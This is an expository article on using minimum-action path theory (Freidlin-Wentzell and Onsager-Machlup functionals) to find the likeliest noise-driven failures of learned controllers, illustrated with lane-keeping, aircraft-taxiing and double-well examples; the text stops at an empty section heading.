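# Minimum-action paths for finding the likeliest route to failure in learned controllers under input noise

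## Learned controllers, sensor noise and the question of the likeliest failure

Minimum-action path methods compute the likeliest way for random noise to carry a system from its normal behaviour to a rare event. Physicists and mathematicians developed them to study phase transitions, chemical reactions and other events that happen too rarely to wait for. The same question arises for a learned controller, or policy. This is a function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions and that engineers train instead of writing rules. Such a controller may keep a car in its lane for months. The camera's estimate of the car's position is slightly wrong at every moment, but the errors nearly always cancel. Very rarely, the errors point the same way for long enough that the car leaves the lane. Many different sequences of errors could cause this. To find the most likely one, the methods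 assign each path a number called its action, which is larger for less likely paths, and then look for the failing path with the smallest action.

### The closed loop

At step k the car has a state, simplified here to a single number xₖ, its distance to the right of the lane centre. The camera and its software produce an observation yₖ, which equals xₖ plus an error nₖ. The policy maps yₖ to a steering action. The action and the physics together determine the next state xₖ₊₁, and the cycle repeats. The controller and the car together form one dynamical system, called the closed loop.

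The random error nₖ is the input noise, and the sequence of errors over one run is the disturbance trajectory. If nothing else in the loop is random, the starting state and the disturbance trajectory determine the run. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) therefore write the simulator as a function f that turns a disturbance trajectory into a trajectory of states. The likelihood of a particular crash then depends only on the likelihood of the noise that produces it.

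An error at one step moves the vehicle and so changes every later observation, which is why checking a network one input at a time does not establish whether the loop is safe. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) studies a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. Once a second, a camera on the wing takes a picture, software shrinks it to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a small neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a rudder command. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives equations for the same aircraft and airport. With p for the offset, θ for the heading error, v for the speed and Δt for the time step, each step adds v Δt sin θ to p, and the steering angle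 is −0.74p − 0.44θ. The network affects the loop only through its estimates of p and θ, but an error in either one changes the next position and the next picture.

The benign regime is the set of states in which the loop stays when there is no noise. For the car it is a single point, the lane centre, while for a walking robot it would be a repeating gait. Julian and colleagues checked for something like it by starting 400 simulated runs up to 5 metres off the centre line and angled up to 20 degrees away from it, under varied cloud and daylight. After 20 seconds the average distance from the line was 0.287 metres and the largest was 1.015 metres.

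Someone has to choose the failure set, which is the set of states that count as failure. Julian and colleagues counted the aircraft as failing if it strayed more than 10 metres from the centre. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) records that Boeing required its own network-based taxiing system to stay within 1.5 metres. The likeliest route to 1.5 metres may be quite different from the likeliest route to 10. Julian and colleagues found a sequence of 26 altered images that took the aircraft past the 10-metre limit, with no pixel changed by more than 2.8% of its range. They chose each alteration to mislead the network as much as the pixel limit allowed, so the result shows that the control loop can fail, but not how often random camera errors would make it fail.

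### Three different tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals for such a test. Falsification searches for any disturbance trajectory that ends in failure. Most-likely-failure analysis searches for the failing trajectory with the highest probability density under a model of the noise. Failure probability estimation estimates how often the loop fails under that model, taking all failing trajectories into account.

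A falsification method that finds many failures may be of little practical use if those failures are very improbable. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the driving software of a commercial truck by adding errors to its estimate of where the nearest vehicle was. The software plans with rules and numerical optimisation, so it is not a learned controller, but the test treats it as a black box and would be the same for one. One of the two search methods produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs, the other in only 3.1%. But the second method's collisions were much more probable, with an average log-probability of about −1,491 against −2,870 for the first, where a value nearer zero means a more probable sequence of errors. An engineer who wanted to know what might happen on the road would therefore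 prefer the second method, even though it found far fewer collisions.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) argues that in driving and similar settings, the surroundings vary too much for designers to eliminate every failure, so it matters which failures are most likely. Finding the likeliest failing trajectory does not by itself give the probability of failure. When the noise is continuous, each exact trajectory has a probability density but zero probability, and many trajectories of moderate density can together outweigh the one with the highest density. Minimum-action methods directly address the problem of finding the likeliest failing trajectory, but they yield an estimate of the failure probability only under further conditions, chiefly that the noise is weak.

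### Why random simulation is too slow

The obvious procedure is plain Monte Carlo simulation, which draws noise at random, runs the simulator, and counts failures. It needs no theory and works well on a poor controller. In the truck study, for example, a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1% of random runs. The method doesn't work on a good controller, because failures are too rare to show up in random runs.

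If a run fails with probability one in a million, a million runs contain one failure on average, but there is a 37% chance that they contain none. The number of runs a tester needs can be calculated from the binomial tail bound, which *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses as its baseline. If M independent runs produce no failure, the largest failure probability e compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − e)ᴹ = 0.05. When e is one in a million, M is about 3 million, so that many runs without a failure would show only that the failure probability is at most one in a million. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a hundred failures, or about 100 million runs. Halving that error takes four times as many runs, because the error is inversely proportional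 to the square root of the number of runs.

Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 random simulations of the truck software in just over 26 hours and saw no collision. By the same bound, this shows only that the collision rate in that scenario is probably below about one in 670. At the same pace, 3 million runs one after another would take about four and a half years. After 1,000 training runs each, the guided methods found collisions within 300 test runs. Importance sampling can also reduce the number of runs needed, by drawing samples from a distribution that favours failures and then correcting for the bias. Dietrich and colleagues apply it to the starting states rather than to sensor noise, and derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence.

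### A running example

A loop simple enough to work by hand is useful for checking every method against a known answer. Let xₖ again be the car's offset to the right of the lane centre, in metres, and suppose that near the centre the policy corrects a tenth of the offset it receives. It receives xₖ + nₖ, so the next offset is xₖ − 0.1(xₖ + nₖ), or

xₖ₊₁ = 0.9 xₖ − 0.1 nₖ.

The errors nₖ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails when x is at least 1, and there is no failure threshold on the left. The camera's typical error is as large as the distance to failure, but the loop still works because it acts on only a tenth of each reading. A real neural network would follow this linear rule only approximately, but the example assumes the rule holds for every observation that matters.

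Without noise, the offset shrinks by a tenth at each step, and less than a tenth of it remains after 22 steps. The benign regime is therefore the point x = 0. With noise, the car's position varies around that point with a standard deviation of about 0.23 metres. Failure is more than four standard deviations away.

The likelihood of a disturbance trajectory is easy to write down. Each error contributes a factor proportional to exp(−nₖ²/2). The errors are independent, so the factors multiply, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

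log-likelihood = constant − ½ (n₀² + n₁² + n₂² + …).

The constant depends only on the number of steps, so among failing trajectories of a given length, the most likely is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Finding it is a least-squares problem with the constraint that the car must end at x ≥ 1.

Two ten-step failures that start from the lane centre show how strongly the sum of squared errors affects probability density. In the first, nine readings are perfect and the tenth has an error of −10, so the camera places the car ten metres too far left and the policy steers it one metre to the right. The sum of squares is 100. In the second, all ten readings have the same error, about −1.54, and the sum is about 23.6. The second trajectory has roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ times the probability density of the first, though none of its individual errors would stand out. It is still not quite the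 likeliest failure, because the least-squares solution uses errors that grow towards the end.

The errors are squared because the noise is assumed to be normal, and a different distribution would penalize them differently. If the errors are normal but their spread varies, one divides each squared error by its variance before adding. In the truck study, the assumed spread grows with the distance to the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors have skewed and complicated errors, but they chose the normal distribution as a specification for the sensor to meet.

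### Drift, diffusion and white noise

The example moves in steps, whereas most of the theory uses continuous time. Its basic object is a stochastic differential equation, which Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory*, write as

dX = b(X) dt + √ε σ dW.

Over a very short time dt, the state X changes by a predictable amount plus a random one. The predictable part comes from the drift b, the velocity the system would have at that state without noise. The random part is the diffusion, whose coefficient σ describes how strongly the noise acts on each component of the state. The small number ε scales all the noise. W is the Wiener process, or Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time t is normal with mean 0 and variance t, regardless of its earlier path.

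White noise is the informal name for the rate of change of W, a jitter whose value at one moment carries no information about its value at the next. It is an idealisation, because the path of W is too jagged to have a rate of change in the ordinary sense. Treating a sensor's noise as white is also a substantive assumption, which fails when glare or fog biases a camera in the same direction for many frames in a row.

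Subtracting xₖ from both sides of the running example gives a change per step of −0.1 xₖ − 0.1 nₖ. If one step is one unit of time, the continuous equation is dX = −0.1 X dt + 0.1 dW. The change in the noise term's sign does not matter because the bell curve is symmetrical. The drift pulls the car back towards the centre in proportion to its offset, and the diffusion shakes it with constant strength. The two versions agree closely, with a long-run standard deviation of 0.224 metres in continuous time and 0.229 metres in steps.

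### Where the path idea came from

The practice of ranking whole paths by probability began in the physics of heat. In *The Onsager-Machlup Function as Lagrangian for the Most Probable Path*, Dürr and Bach (1978) credit Lars Onsager and Stefan Machlup (1953) with first basing a theory of fluctuations on the probability of paths. Onsager and Machlup treated only linear drift and constant diffusion, as in the lane-keeping example, and others extended the theory to nonlinear systems. Because any single path has probability zero, Dürr and Bach define the "most probable path" by comparing the probabilities that the system stays inside thin tubes of equal width around different paths.

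A second line of work came from mathematics. Kifer (2013), in a review of *Random perturbations of dynamical systems*, traces the problem of small random disturbances to Pontryagin, Andronov and Vitt in 1933. The decisive paper was Venttsel' and Freidlin (1970), *On small random perturbations of dynamical systems*. Venttsel' is also spelled Wentzell, hence the name "Freidlin-Wentzell theory". They multiplied the noise by a small number ε and showed that the probability of staying close to a given path φ behaves like exp(−I(φ)/2ε²), where I(φ) is a non-negative number that depends on the path. Halving ε makes the exponent four times as large. As the noise weakens, nearly all the probability of the rare event therefore concentrates around the path with the smallest I, even if the values for other paths are only slightly larger. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden call this path the "least unlikely" one.

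One of the 1970 results is closely related to the question about controllers. Suppose the noise-free motion draws every state in some region to a single fixed point, and one point on the region's edge has a lower minimum of I than all the others. Then, as Kifer explains, the probability that the system leaves the region near that point tends to one as the noise goes to zero. When a controller is in use, its sensor noise has a fixed strength, and whether it is small enough for the result to be a good guide depends on the particular loop.

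## The action: how a noise-driven path gets a likelihood

### The running example solved

In the lane-keeping example, the most likely failure is the sequence of camera errors with the smallest sum of squares that still brings the car to x = 1. To find it, we need to know how much each error adds to the final offset. An error n at the last step moves the car by −0.1n. The same error one step earlier also moves it by −0.1n, but the policy corrects a tenth of that at the last step, leaving −0.09n. An error n that occurs m steps before the last contributes −0.1 × 0.9ᵐ × n, and the contributions must add up to 1.

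The cheapest way to reach that total is to make each error proportional to its influence on the result. If one error were large for its influence and another small, shifting some of the work from the first to the second would give the same offset with a smaller sum of squares. So the error m steps before the last is −c × 0.9ᵐ for some constant c. If the run is long enough for its start not to matter, the constraint becomes

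0.1c (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.1c / 0.19 = 1,

which gives c = 1.9. Counted back from the last step, the errors are −1.9, −1.71, −1.54, −1.39 and so on. Their squares add up to 19. The action is half that sum, so the least action is 9.5.

Over the last steps the car's offset rises through 0.81 and 0.9 to 1 metre. When the car is 0.9 metres to the right of the centre, the camera places it 1 metre to the left, and the policy steers it further right. All the errors have the same sign and none is extreme, since an error of at least 1.9 standard deviations in a given direction occurs about once in 35 readings. An alarm that reacts only to readings more than three standard deviations out would not go off on this path. The failure is rare because so many moderate errors in a row seldom have the same sign.

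If the car starts from the lane centre and has only ten steps, the same calculation gives errors that grow in size from 0.84 to 2.16. Their sum of squares is 21.6, slightly lower than the 23.6 for ten equal errors. The extra time in the longer run lowers the sum only to 19.

The action gives the exponent of a probability but not the factor in front of the exponential, called the prefactor. With the exponent alone, the estimate is exp(−9.5), or about 75 in a million. The true probability of finding the car beyond 1 metre at a given moment is about 6.5 in a million, based on the normal distribution with standard deviation 0.229. The estimate is therefore too high by a factor of 11, although the action correctly identifies the path.

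### The Freidlin-Wentzell action

The same reasoning works in continuous time. Take the equation dX = b(X) dt + √ε σ dW in one dimension, choose a path φ(t), and cut it into short steps of length Δt. Over one step the change in X is normal with mean b(φ)Δt and variance εσ²Δt. The density of the change Δφ that the path requires is then proportional to

exp(−(Δφ − b(φ)Δt)² / (2εσ²Δt)).

The steps are independent, so the exponents add, as the squared errors did in the running example. If φ̇ is the path's velocity, Δφ is about φ̇Δt, and the sum of the exponents turns into an integral. The density of the whole path is proportional to exp(−S(φ)/ε), where

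S(φ) = ½ ∫ (φ̇ − b(φ))² / σ² dt.

This is the Freidlin-Wentzell action. In *A Primer on Noise-Induced Transitions in Applied Dynamical Systems*, Forgoston and Moore (2018) instead derive it from the density of the noise. They replace the noise with the path's velocity minus the drift, which is the noise needed to produce that path.

With several state variables, the noise has a covariance matrix a = σσᵀ, and (φ̇ − b)·a⁻¹(φ̇ − b) replaces the squared gap divided by σ². The same gap between velocity and drift therefore adds less to the action in a direction where the noise is stronger. If some direction receives no noise, a has no inverse and the formula needs changing. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, a review of how long noisy systems take to leave a stable state, describes the action as the "cost of tracking" a path instead of following the noise-free motion. The action is zero only for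 a path that follows the drift exactly.

For the continuous version of the running example, with ε set to 1 and σ to 0.1, the least action is 10 instead of 9.5 because the continuous car wanders slightly less.

This derivation is only a sketch, because the constant in front of the density grows without limit as the steps get shorter. Venttsel' and Freidlin's rigorous result concerns the probability that X stays in a thin tube of fixed width around φ. In the present notation, that probability behaves like exp(−S(φ)/ε) as ε goes to zero, which Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden explain means that the ratio of their logarithms tends to 1. A constant factor, such as 11, doesn't change that limit. For an event that many paths can produce, such as reaching the failure set by time T, the exponent uses the smallest action among those paths.

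Authors scale the noise differently, so their formulas look different. Berglund multiplies the noise by √(2ε), so he has 2ε in the exponent where Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden have ε. The formulas here all use √ε.

### The Onsager-Machlup functional

The Freidlin-Wentzell result keeps the tube's width fixed while the noise weakens. Dürr and Bach's comparison of equally wide tubes instead keeps the noise fixed and makes the tubes thinner. The ratio between the probabilities of two tubes of equal duration then has a limit. The Onsager-Machlup functional is the function OM of a path for which

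P(tube around φ) / P(tube around ψ) → exp(OM(ψ) − OM(φ))

as the width goes to zero. Selk and Honnappa (2022), in *The Small-Noise Limit of the Most Likely Element*, explain that it does the work of a negative log-density in a space of paths, where no ordinary density exists. For constant σ it equals

OM(φ) = S(φ)/ε + ½ ∫ div b(φ) dt.

The new term contains the divergence of the drift, which is the sum of the derivatives ∂bᵢ/∂xᵢ. In one dimension, the divergence is the slope b′. It is negative where neighbouring noise-free paths draw together and positive where they spread apart.

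Kappler and Adhikari (2020), in *Stochastic action for tubes*, show where this term comes from by calculating the rate at which noisy runs leave a tube of radius R. The largest part of the rate is proportional to 1/R² and is what pure diffusion would give. It is the same for every path, so it cancels in the ratio. The next part does not depend on R and is exactly the integrand of the Onsager-Machlup functional. A converging drift pushes runs back towards the middle of the tube, so they leave less often and the tube is more probable, while a diverging drift has the opposite effect.

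Gladrow, Keyser and colleagues (2020) measured the effect experimentally in *Experimental measurement of relative path probabilities and stochastic actions*. They used light to create two energy wells in a narrow water-filled channel and filmed a particle 500 nanometres across at 1,000 frames per second. They recorded about 104 minutes of motion and compared a tube leading from one well to the other in 20 seconds with a tube that stayed in one well. No recorded run stayed in the tube for the full 20 seconds, so they joined short pieces of the recordings, which is legitimate if the particle's next move depends only on its present position. They then extrapolated the results to a tube of zero width. The Onsager-Machlup functional gave good predictions of the measured rates and the most probable path between the wells, but the Freidlin-Wentzell action did not.

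The two functionals agree when the noise is weak enough. Multiplying OM by ε gives the Freidlin-Wentzell action plus (ε/2) ∫ div b dt, and for a fixed duration the extra term vanishes with ε. Selk and Honnappa prove that, under suitable conditions, the minimising paths also converge, and extend the result beyond ordinary stochastic differential equations. How weak the noise must be depends on the duration. Gladrow and colleagues calculated both paths for a range of temperatures, holding the particle's friction and forces fixed. For durations above about 100 seconds, the paths differed even at the lowest temperatures they tried. This is probably because waiting at a fixed point adds nothing to the Freidlin-Wentzell action, so over a long wait even a small divergence term can determine where the path spends its time.

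They also agree at any noise strength when the divergence is the same everywhere. In the running example, the drift is −0.1x, its slope is −0.1 for every x, and the extra term is −0.05 times the duration. This term adds the same amount to every path of a given duration, so it cannot change their order. The divergence would vary with the state for a neural network that steers sharply at some offsets and gently at others.

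The Freidlin-Wentzell and Onsager-Machlup paths can differ because they are most probable in different senses. Dutra, Teixeira and Aguirre (2014), in *Maximum a Posteriori State Path Estimation*, prove that minimising the Freidlin-Wentzell action, which omits the divergence term, gives the state path produced by the most probable path of the noise, while minimising the Onsager-Machlup action, which includes the term, gives the centre of the most probable thin tube of states. As an example, they used the drift tanh(x), for which the exact probabilities are known, divided time into steps and looked for the most probable sequence of states. The simplest approximation, which evaluates the drift at the start of each step, gave a sequence that converged to the Freidlin-Wentzell path as the steps shrank. Averaging the drift over both ends of each step led to the Onsager-Machlup path, as did using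 the exact probabilities.

For a controller, the question is usually which disturbance trajectory is most likely to cause a failure. That question is about the noise, so the action without the divergence term is the natural choice even when the noise isn't weak. If the controller reads its camera at fixed intervals, the problem is simpler because the errors form a finite list with an ordinary density, and the sum of squares in the running example is exact. The Onsager-Machlup functional matters when the question is which states the loop will pass through, but even then the path it selects, the centre of an infinitely thin tube, may not resemble the runs that fail.

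### Equations for the path and the co-state

A minimum-action path satisfies differential equations, which one can derive by treating the noise as a control. In one dimension with σ = 1, let η(t) be the push that the noise gives, so that ẋ = b(x) + η. The task is to minimise ½ ∫ η² dt among the pushes that take x from its start to its target. As Forgoston and Moore show, one can attach a multiplier λ(t) to the equation of motion and look for a path where no small change improves

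∫ [ ½η² + λ(ẋ − b(x) − η) ] dt.

Small changes in η leave this unchanged to first order only if η = λ, and small changes in x do so only if λ̇ = −b′(x)λ, which follows from an integration by parts. The multiplier λ, called the co-state, here equals the push that the noise must supply at each moment.

With several state variables the equations become

ẋ = b(x) + aλ,  λ̇ = −(∇b(x))ᵀλ,

where ∇b is the matrix of derivatives ∂bᵢ/∂xⱼ and ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. These are Hamilton's equations, the form in which classical mechanics describes a moving body by its position and momentum, with the co-state in the role of momentum. The corresponding energy is H = b·λ + ½ λ·aλ, and it stays constant along the path. It is zero for a path that leaves a fixed point and takes as long as it likes.

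In one dimension, eliminating λ gives the second-order Euler-Lagrange equation ẍ = b(x)b′(x). *Data-driven method to learn the most probable transition pathway* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2021) gives the equations for both functionals. The Onsager-Machlup version has an extra term, (ε/2)b″(x) in one dimension, which disappears when the drift is a straight line, as in the running example.

In that example the co-state equation is λ̇ = 0.1λ, so the push grows exponentially as failure approaches. This is the continuous counterpart of errors that grow by a factor of 1/0.9 at each step. The path is x = exp(0.1t), for t from the distant past up to 0, and the co-state along it is 20x. The co-state's final value, 20, is the rate at which the least action rises as the failure threshold moves outwards. Moving the threshold from 1 metre to 1.1 raises the action from 10 to 12.1 and makes failure about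 eight times less likely.

The random motion has now become a deterministic problem with twice as many variables. The boundary conditions make it hard to solve, because they give the path's position at the start and the end but the co-state at neither, so one can't simply integrate forwards. The equations may also have several solutions. Duan, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Geometric Methods for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* that a solution need not be the path of least action, because the equations only rule out improvement by small changes. Anyone who finds several solutions has to compare their actions. Even the solution with the least action is a smooth curve, so it is not "a genuine path" of the noisy system, as Huang, Huang and Duan (2021) note in *The Most Probable Transition Paths of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*.

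### The quasipotential and the time to failure

A controller in continuous use can fail at any time, so the relevant number is the least action over all durations. The quasipotential V(x) is this least action for reaching the state x from the benign regime. In the continuous running example, V(x) = 10x², so the least action needed to reach x = 1 is 10.

If the noise-free motion leads to a single fixed point from every starting state, the long-run density of the loop's state behaves like exp(−V(x)/ε) when the noise is weak, where V is the quasipotential. In the running example this is exact even at the actual noise strength, since exp(−10x²) is the bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.224.

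It also gives the mean time to failure. Let V* be the smallest value of V on the edge of the failure set, and suppose that the noise-free motion from every state outside the failure set leads back to the fixed point. Freidlin and Wentzell proved that the mean time to failure then behaves like exp(V*/ε). Berglund's sketch of the proof treats the run as a series of attempts. The loop spends nearly all its time close to the fixed point. In each stretch of a certain fixed length, it has a probability of about exp(−V*/ε) of reaching the failure set, and if it doesn't, it returns to the fixed point before trying again. The average number of attempts is one over that probability. Berglund also reports Day's 1983 result that the time to failure approximately follows an exponential distribution, so a loop that has run for a long time is about as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just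 settled down.

### The double well

The standard nonlinear example is a particle in a landscape with two valleys. The landscape's height is U(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, and the drift is the downhill slope, b(x) = −U′(x) = x − x³. The valley floors are at x = ±1, where U = −1/4, and the ridge between them peaks at x = 0, where U = 0, so the barrier is 1/4 high. We set σ = 1, start the particle at x = −1, and count crossing the ridge as failure.

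One can find the least action without solving any differential equation. The action is ½ ∫ (ẋ + U′)² dt. Since (ẋ + U′)² equals (ẋ − U′)² + 4ẋU′, and ẋU′ is the rate at which the particle gains height, the action becomes

S = ½ ∫ (ẋ − U′(x))² dt + 2 [U(end) − U(start)].

The second term depends only on the endpoints. The first is never negative, and it is zero when ẋ = U′(x), which is the noise-free motion reversed. The most likely path up the hill is therefore the noise-free path down it, run backwards in time. Its action is 1/2, twice the barrier height. Once over the top, the particle rolls down the other side without noise, which adds nothing to the action.

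During the climb, the noise must supply a push of 2U′(x). This push is greatest at about x = −0.58, where the slope is steepest, and falls to zero at the top. In the running example, the push instead keeps growing until failure, because the policy is still pulling the car back when the car crosses the line.

The mean time to cross grows like exp(0.5/ε). Kramers' law, the subject of Berglund's review, also gives the prefactor, which depends on the curvature of the landscape at the valley floor and at the ridge. Here the prefactor is 2π/√2, or about 4.4. The mean time to reach the other valley is about 660 units at ε = 0.1 and about 98,000 at ε = 0.05, so halving ε makes the wait almost 150 times longer.

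Forgoston and Moore tested the exponential law by simulating 10,000 particles at several noise strengths in a different landscape, with a single valley and a barrier of height 1/2. The theory predicts that the logarithm of the mean escape time, plotted against 2/ε, forms a straight line whose slope is the barrier height, and they measured a slope of 0.5. They also calculated how the best path changes when time is limited. The reversed path takes infinitely long, because the particle leaves the valley floor and reaches the ridge infinitely slowly. With only half a unit of time, the best path is close to a straight line at constant speed, and its action is higher. With 4 units, the action was indistinguishable from its value with unlimited time.

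### Why most controllers do not fail in reverse

The running example follows the same pattern as the double well. Without noise, an offset of 1 shrinks to 0.9 and then to 0.81, and the likeliest failure passes through the same values in the opposite order. If every controller behaved this way, one could find the likeliest failure simply by starting the noise-free loop at the edge of the failure set, recording how it recovers, and reversing the recording.

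It works in these two cases because the drift is the downhill slope of a landscape. In one dimension every drift has this form. With more variables and uniform noise, the drift has this form only if the effect of variable j on the rate of change of variable i equals the effect of i on the rate of change of j. Controllers generally lack this symmetry. In the taxiing aircraft, pointing the nose to the right makes the offset to the right grow, whereas an offset to the right makes the controller turn the nose to the left, so the two effects have opposite signs. A reversed recovery would require the aircraft to taxi backwards, moving away from the centre line with its nose pointing towards it, which camera errors cannot make it do.

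The reversed path can have a larger action than the minimum-action path. Suppose the noise-free state spirals in towards the origin of a plane, approaching it at a rate of 1 and rotating clockwise at a rate of 2, with equal noise in all directions. Completing the square as before shows that the minimum-action path to a distance r spirals outwards while still turning clockwise, and that its action is r². The reversed recovery spirals outwards anticlockwise, so the noise has to overcome the rotation as well as the inward pull, and the action is 5r². At r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponential factors are exp(−10) for the minimum-action path and exp(−50) for the reversed one.

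A system without a potential still has a quasipotential. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) introduces it as a generalisation of the potential to such irreversible systems, and the result about mean exit times still holds. However, Duan and colleagues note that without a gradient, the system generally can't be pictured as a particle crossing an energy barrier. Grafke, Schäfer and Vanden-Eijnden (2016) point out in *Long Term Effects of Small Random Perturbations on Dynamical Systems* that the simpler computational methods fail too. For a typical learned controller, both the path and its action must therefore be found by numerical minimisation.

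## Writing a learned controller as a noise-driven system

The formulas for the action require a drift and a diffusion, which an engineer has to construct from a trained network, a simulator and a sensor with a known error. This involves several choices, some of which change the estimated failure probability by many powers of ten.

### What has to be specified first

The state must contain everything that determines what the closed loop does next. If a policy averages its recent readings, or is a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, two cars at the same offset may steer differently because their earlier camera readings differed. The state must then include the average or the memory as well as the offset. It must also include the internal variables of any estimator, the software that infers unmeasured quantities from noisy readings. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023),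 in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, test a simulated lunar lander with six state variables whose sensors give noisy readings of only three quantities.

The noise law gives the density of each error, so it determines how much one kind of error adds to the action relative to another. In a second test by Delecki and colleagues, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing, and the disturbances include the pedestrian's acceleration as well as sensor errors. The assumed variance is 0.01 for lateral acceleration and 0.1 for longitudinal acceleration, so a lateral acceleration adds ten times as much to the action as a longitudinal one of the same size.

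The benign regime determines where the path starts. A lunar landing is a single descent with no such regime, so its path has to start from a given initial state. The failure set and the time horizon determine where and when the path may end. In a third test, a neural network balances a pendulum with a motor that is too weak to recover once the pendulum leans more than 0.5 radians, so that angle is the edge of the failure set. The horizon is 5 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a disturbance trajectory consists of 50 torques. A shorter horizon can raise the least action, as the ten-step limit did in the lane-keeping example, but cannot lower it.

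### How a sensor error reaches the state

A gust of wind pushes a car sideways whatever the policy does, but a camera error affects the car only if the policy reacts to it. Let F be the physics, so that the next state is F(x, u) when the policy outputs the action u, and let π be the policy. With an observation error n, the next state is F(x, π(x + n)). For a small error this is approximately

F(x, π(x)) + B(x) J(x) n.

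The matrix B contains the derivatives of F with respect to the action and describes how strongly the vehicle responds to its controls. The policy Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the policy's outputs with respect to its inputs, acts as a gain on the noise. Software for training networks can compute J by automatic differentiation, as *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) points out.

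In the lane-keeping example, B is 1 and J is −0.1 everywhere. If the policy corrected a fraction κ of the offset instead of a tenth, the least action would be 1/κ − ½, so halving the gain from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the least action from 9.5 to 19.5. It also slows the return to the centre, which would matter if there were also wind.

Trained policies often have a much higher gain than they need. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) warns that slight observation noise can trigger extreme actions in robots. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on simulated walking and hopping robots. They added uniform noise of up to half of each input's usual standard deviation. The average score of a hopping robot trained by a standard method fell from 2,658 to 1,343. When they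 also penalised changes in the action from one step to the next during training, the score with the same noise was 1,743.

The strength of the effective noise varies with the state because J does. Mathematicians call such noise multiplicative, and noise of constant strength additive. Where the policy is flat, for example because the steering has reached its limit, J is zero and a small error has no effect.

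The effective noise is also degenerate whenever there are fewer actions than state variables, so it can't push the state in every direction. The taxiing aircraft has two state variables, its offset p and heading error θ, and one action, the steering angle φ. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the heading changes by (v/L)Δt tan φ per step, where L is the distance between the front and back wheels. An error in the network's estimate of p or θ changes the steering angle, which changes the heading first and the offset only later. If the errors in p and θ are in the ratio 0.44 to −0.74, they cancel in the steering formula and the steering angle doesn't change.

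When the noise is degenerate, the covariance matrix a has no inverse, so one minimises ½ ∫ |η|² dt directly, over the pushes η that satisfy ẋ = b(x) + σ(x)η. A path that no push can produce, such as one where the aircraft slides sideways, has infinite action. *Optimal Transition Paths for AMOC Collapse and Recovery* (2023), a study of an Atlantic ocean current, likewise treats the minimiser as the path whose forcing is most likely. Hamilton's equations still work because they contain the matrix a rather than its inverse, as Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden show.

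### Why white noise cannot go into the network

The strength of the effective noise depends on how often the controller reads its sensor. Suppose the camera in the lane-keeping example takes twice as many pictures, and the policy makes half the correction after each one. If the errors remain independent and equally large, this is again the case κ = 0.05, and the least action is 19.5 instead of 9.5 because more of the errors cancel before the car has moved far. If successive pictures share the same error, for example because of glare, the faster camera does not have this benefit.

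White noise is the limit of increasingly frequent independent errors. Each error must grow in proportion to 1/√Δt as the interval Δt shrinks, so that the combined effect of the errors stays the same. At 10,000 readings per unit of time, a typical reading would be wrong by 100 metres. A linear policy can cope because it adds up the errors, which average out. A network with a steering limit would swing between full left and full right almost at random and would no longer correct the offset. The expression π(x + white noise) therefore has no useful meaning for a nonlinear network. The noise has to be moved outside the network by linearising before taking the continuous-time limit.

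Even then the equation is ambiguous, because σ(x) changes while the noise acts. *A Wong-Zakai theorem for stochastic PDEs* (2014) summarises the classical result of Wong and Zakai. If one replaces the Brownian path with finer and finer smooth approximations, the solutions approach those of a Stratonovich equation, which in effect evaluates σ at the middle of each short step. The more common Itô convention evaluates σ at the start, and describes the same process only if one adds the correction ½σσ′ to the drift (in one dimension). *A theory of generalised coordinates for stochastic differential equations* (2024) notes that the drift changes in this way only when the noise is not additive. The Itô convention fits a controller with independent errors at each reading, since the policy reacts to each error from the state at the start of the step. The correction is proportional to ε, so it does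 not affect the Freidlin-Wentzell action.

### Minimising over the disturbances directly

The alternative is to keep the discrete steps and leave the network as it is. If R is the covariance matrix of a single reading's error and the errors are normal, the likeliest failure over N steps minimises

½ Σ nₖᵀ R⁻¹ nₖ

subject to xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, π(xₖ + nₖ)) and x_N in the failure set. This is the least-squares problem of the lane-keeping example with the real simulator in place of the straight-line rule. It needs no small-error approximation and no inverse of a degenerate matrix, and an estimator or a memory is simply part of the simulation. The unknowns are the errors themselves, so their number is the number of sensor values times the number of steps.

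Delecki and colleagues use this formulation to sample from the failure distribution, but their way of computing gradients would work equally well for a minimiser. They write the simulator and policy so that both can be differentiated automatically, run the loop forward, and compute the derivative of the outcome with respect to every disturbance. The condition "the run must fail" has no useful gradient, because it treats a run that narrowly avoids failure the same as one that stays far from it. They therefore replace it with a bell curve in the distance to failure, with a variance between 0.01 and 0.1.

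A minimiser has to narrow that curve as it proceeds. In the lane-keeping example, the path that best balances small errors against a small distance to failure stops short of failure, at 0.34 metres with a variance of 0.1 and at 0.84 metres with a variance of 0.01.

### Where linearisation goes wrong

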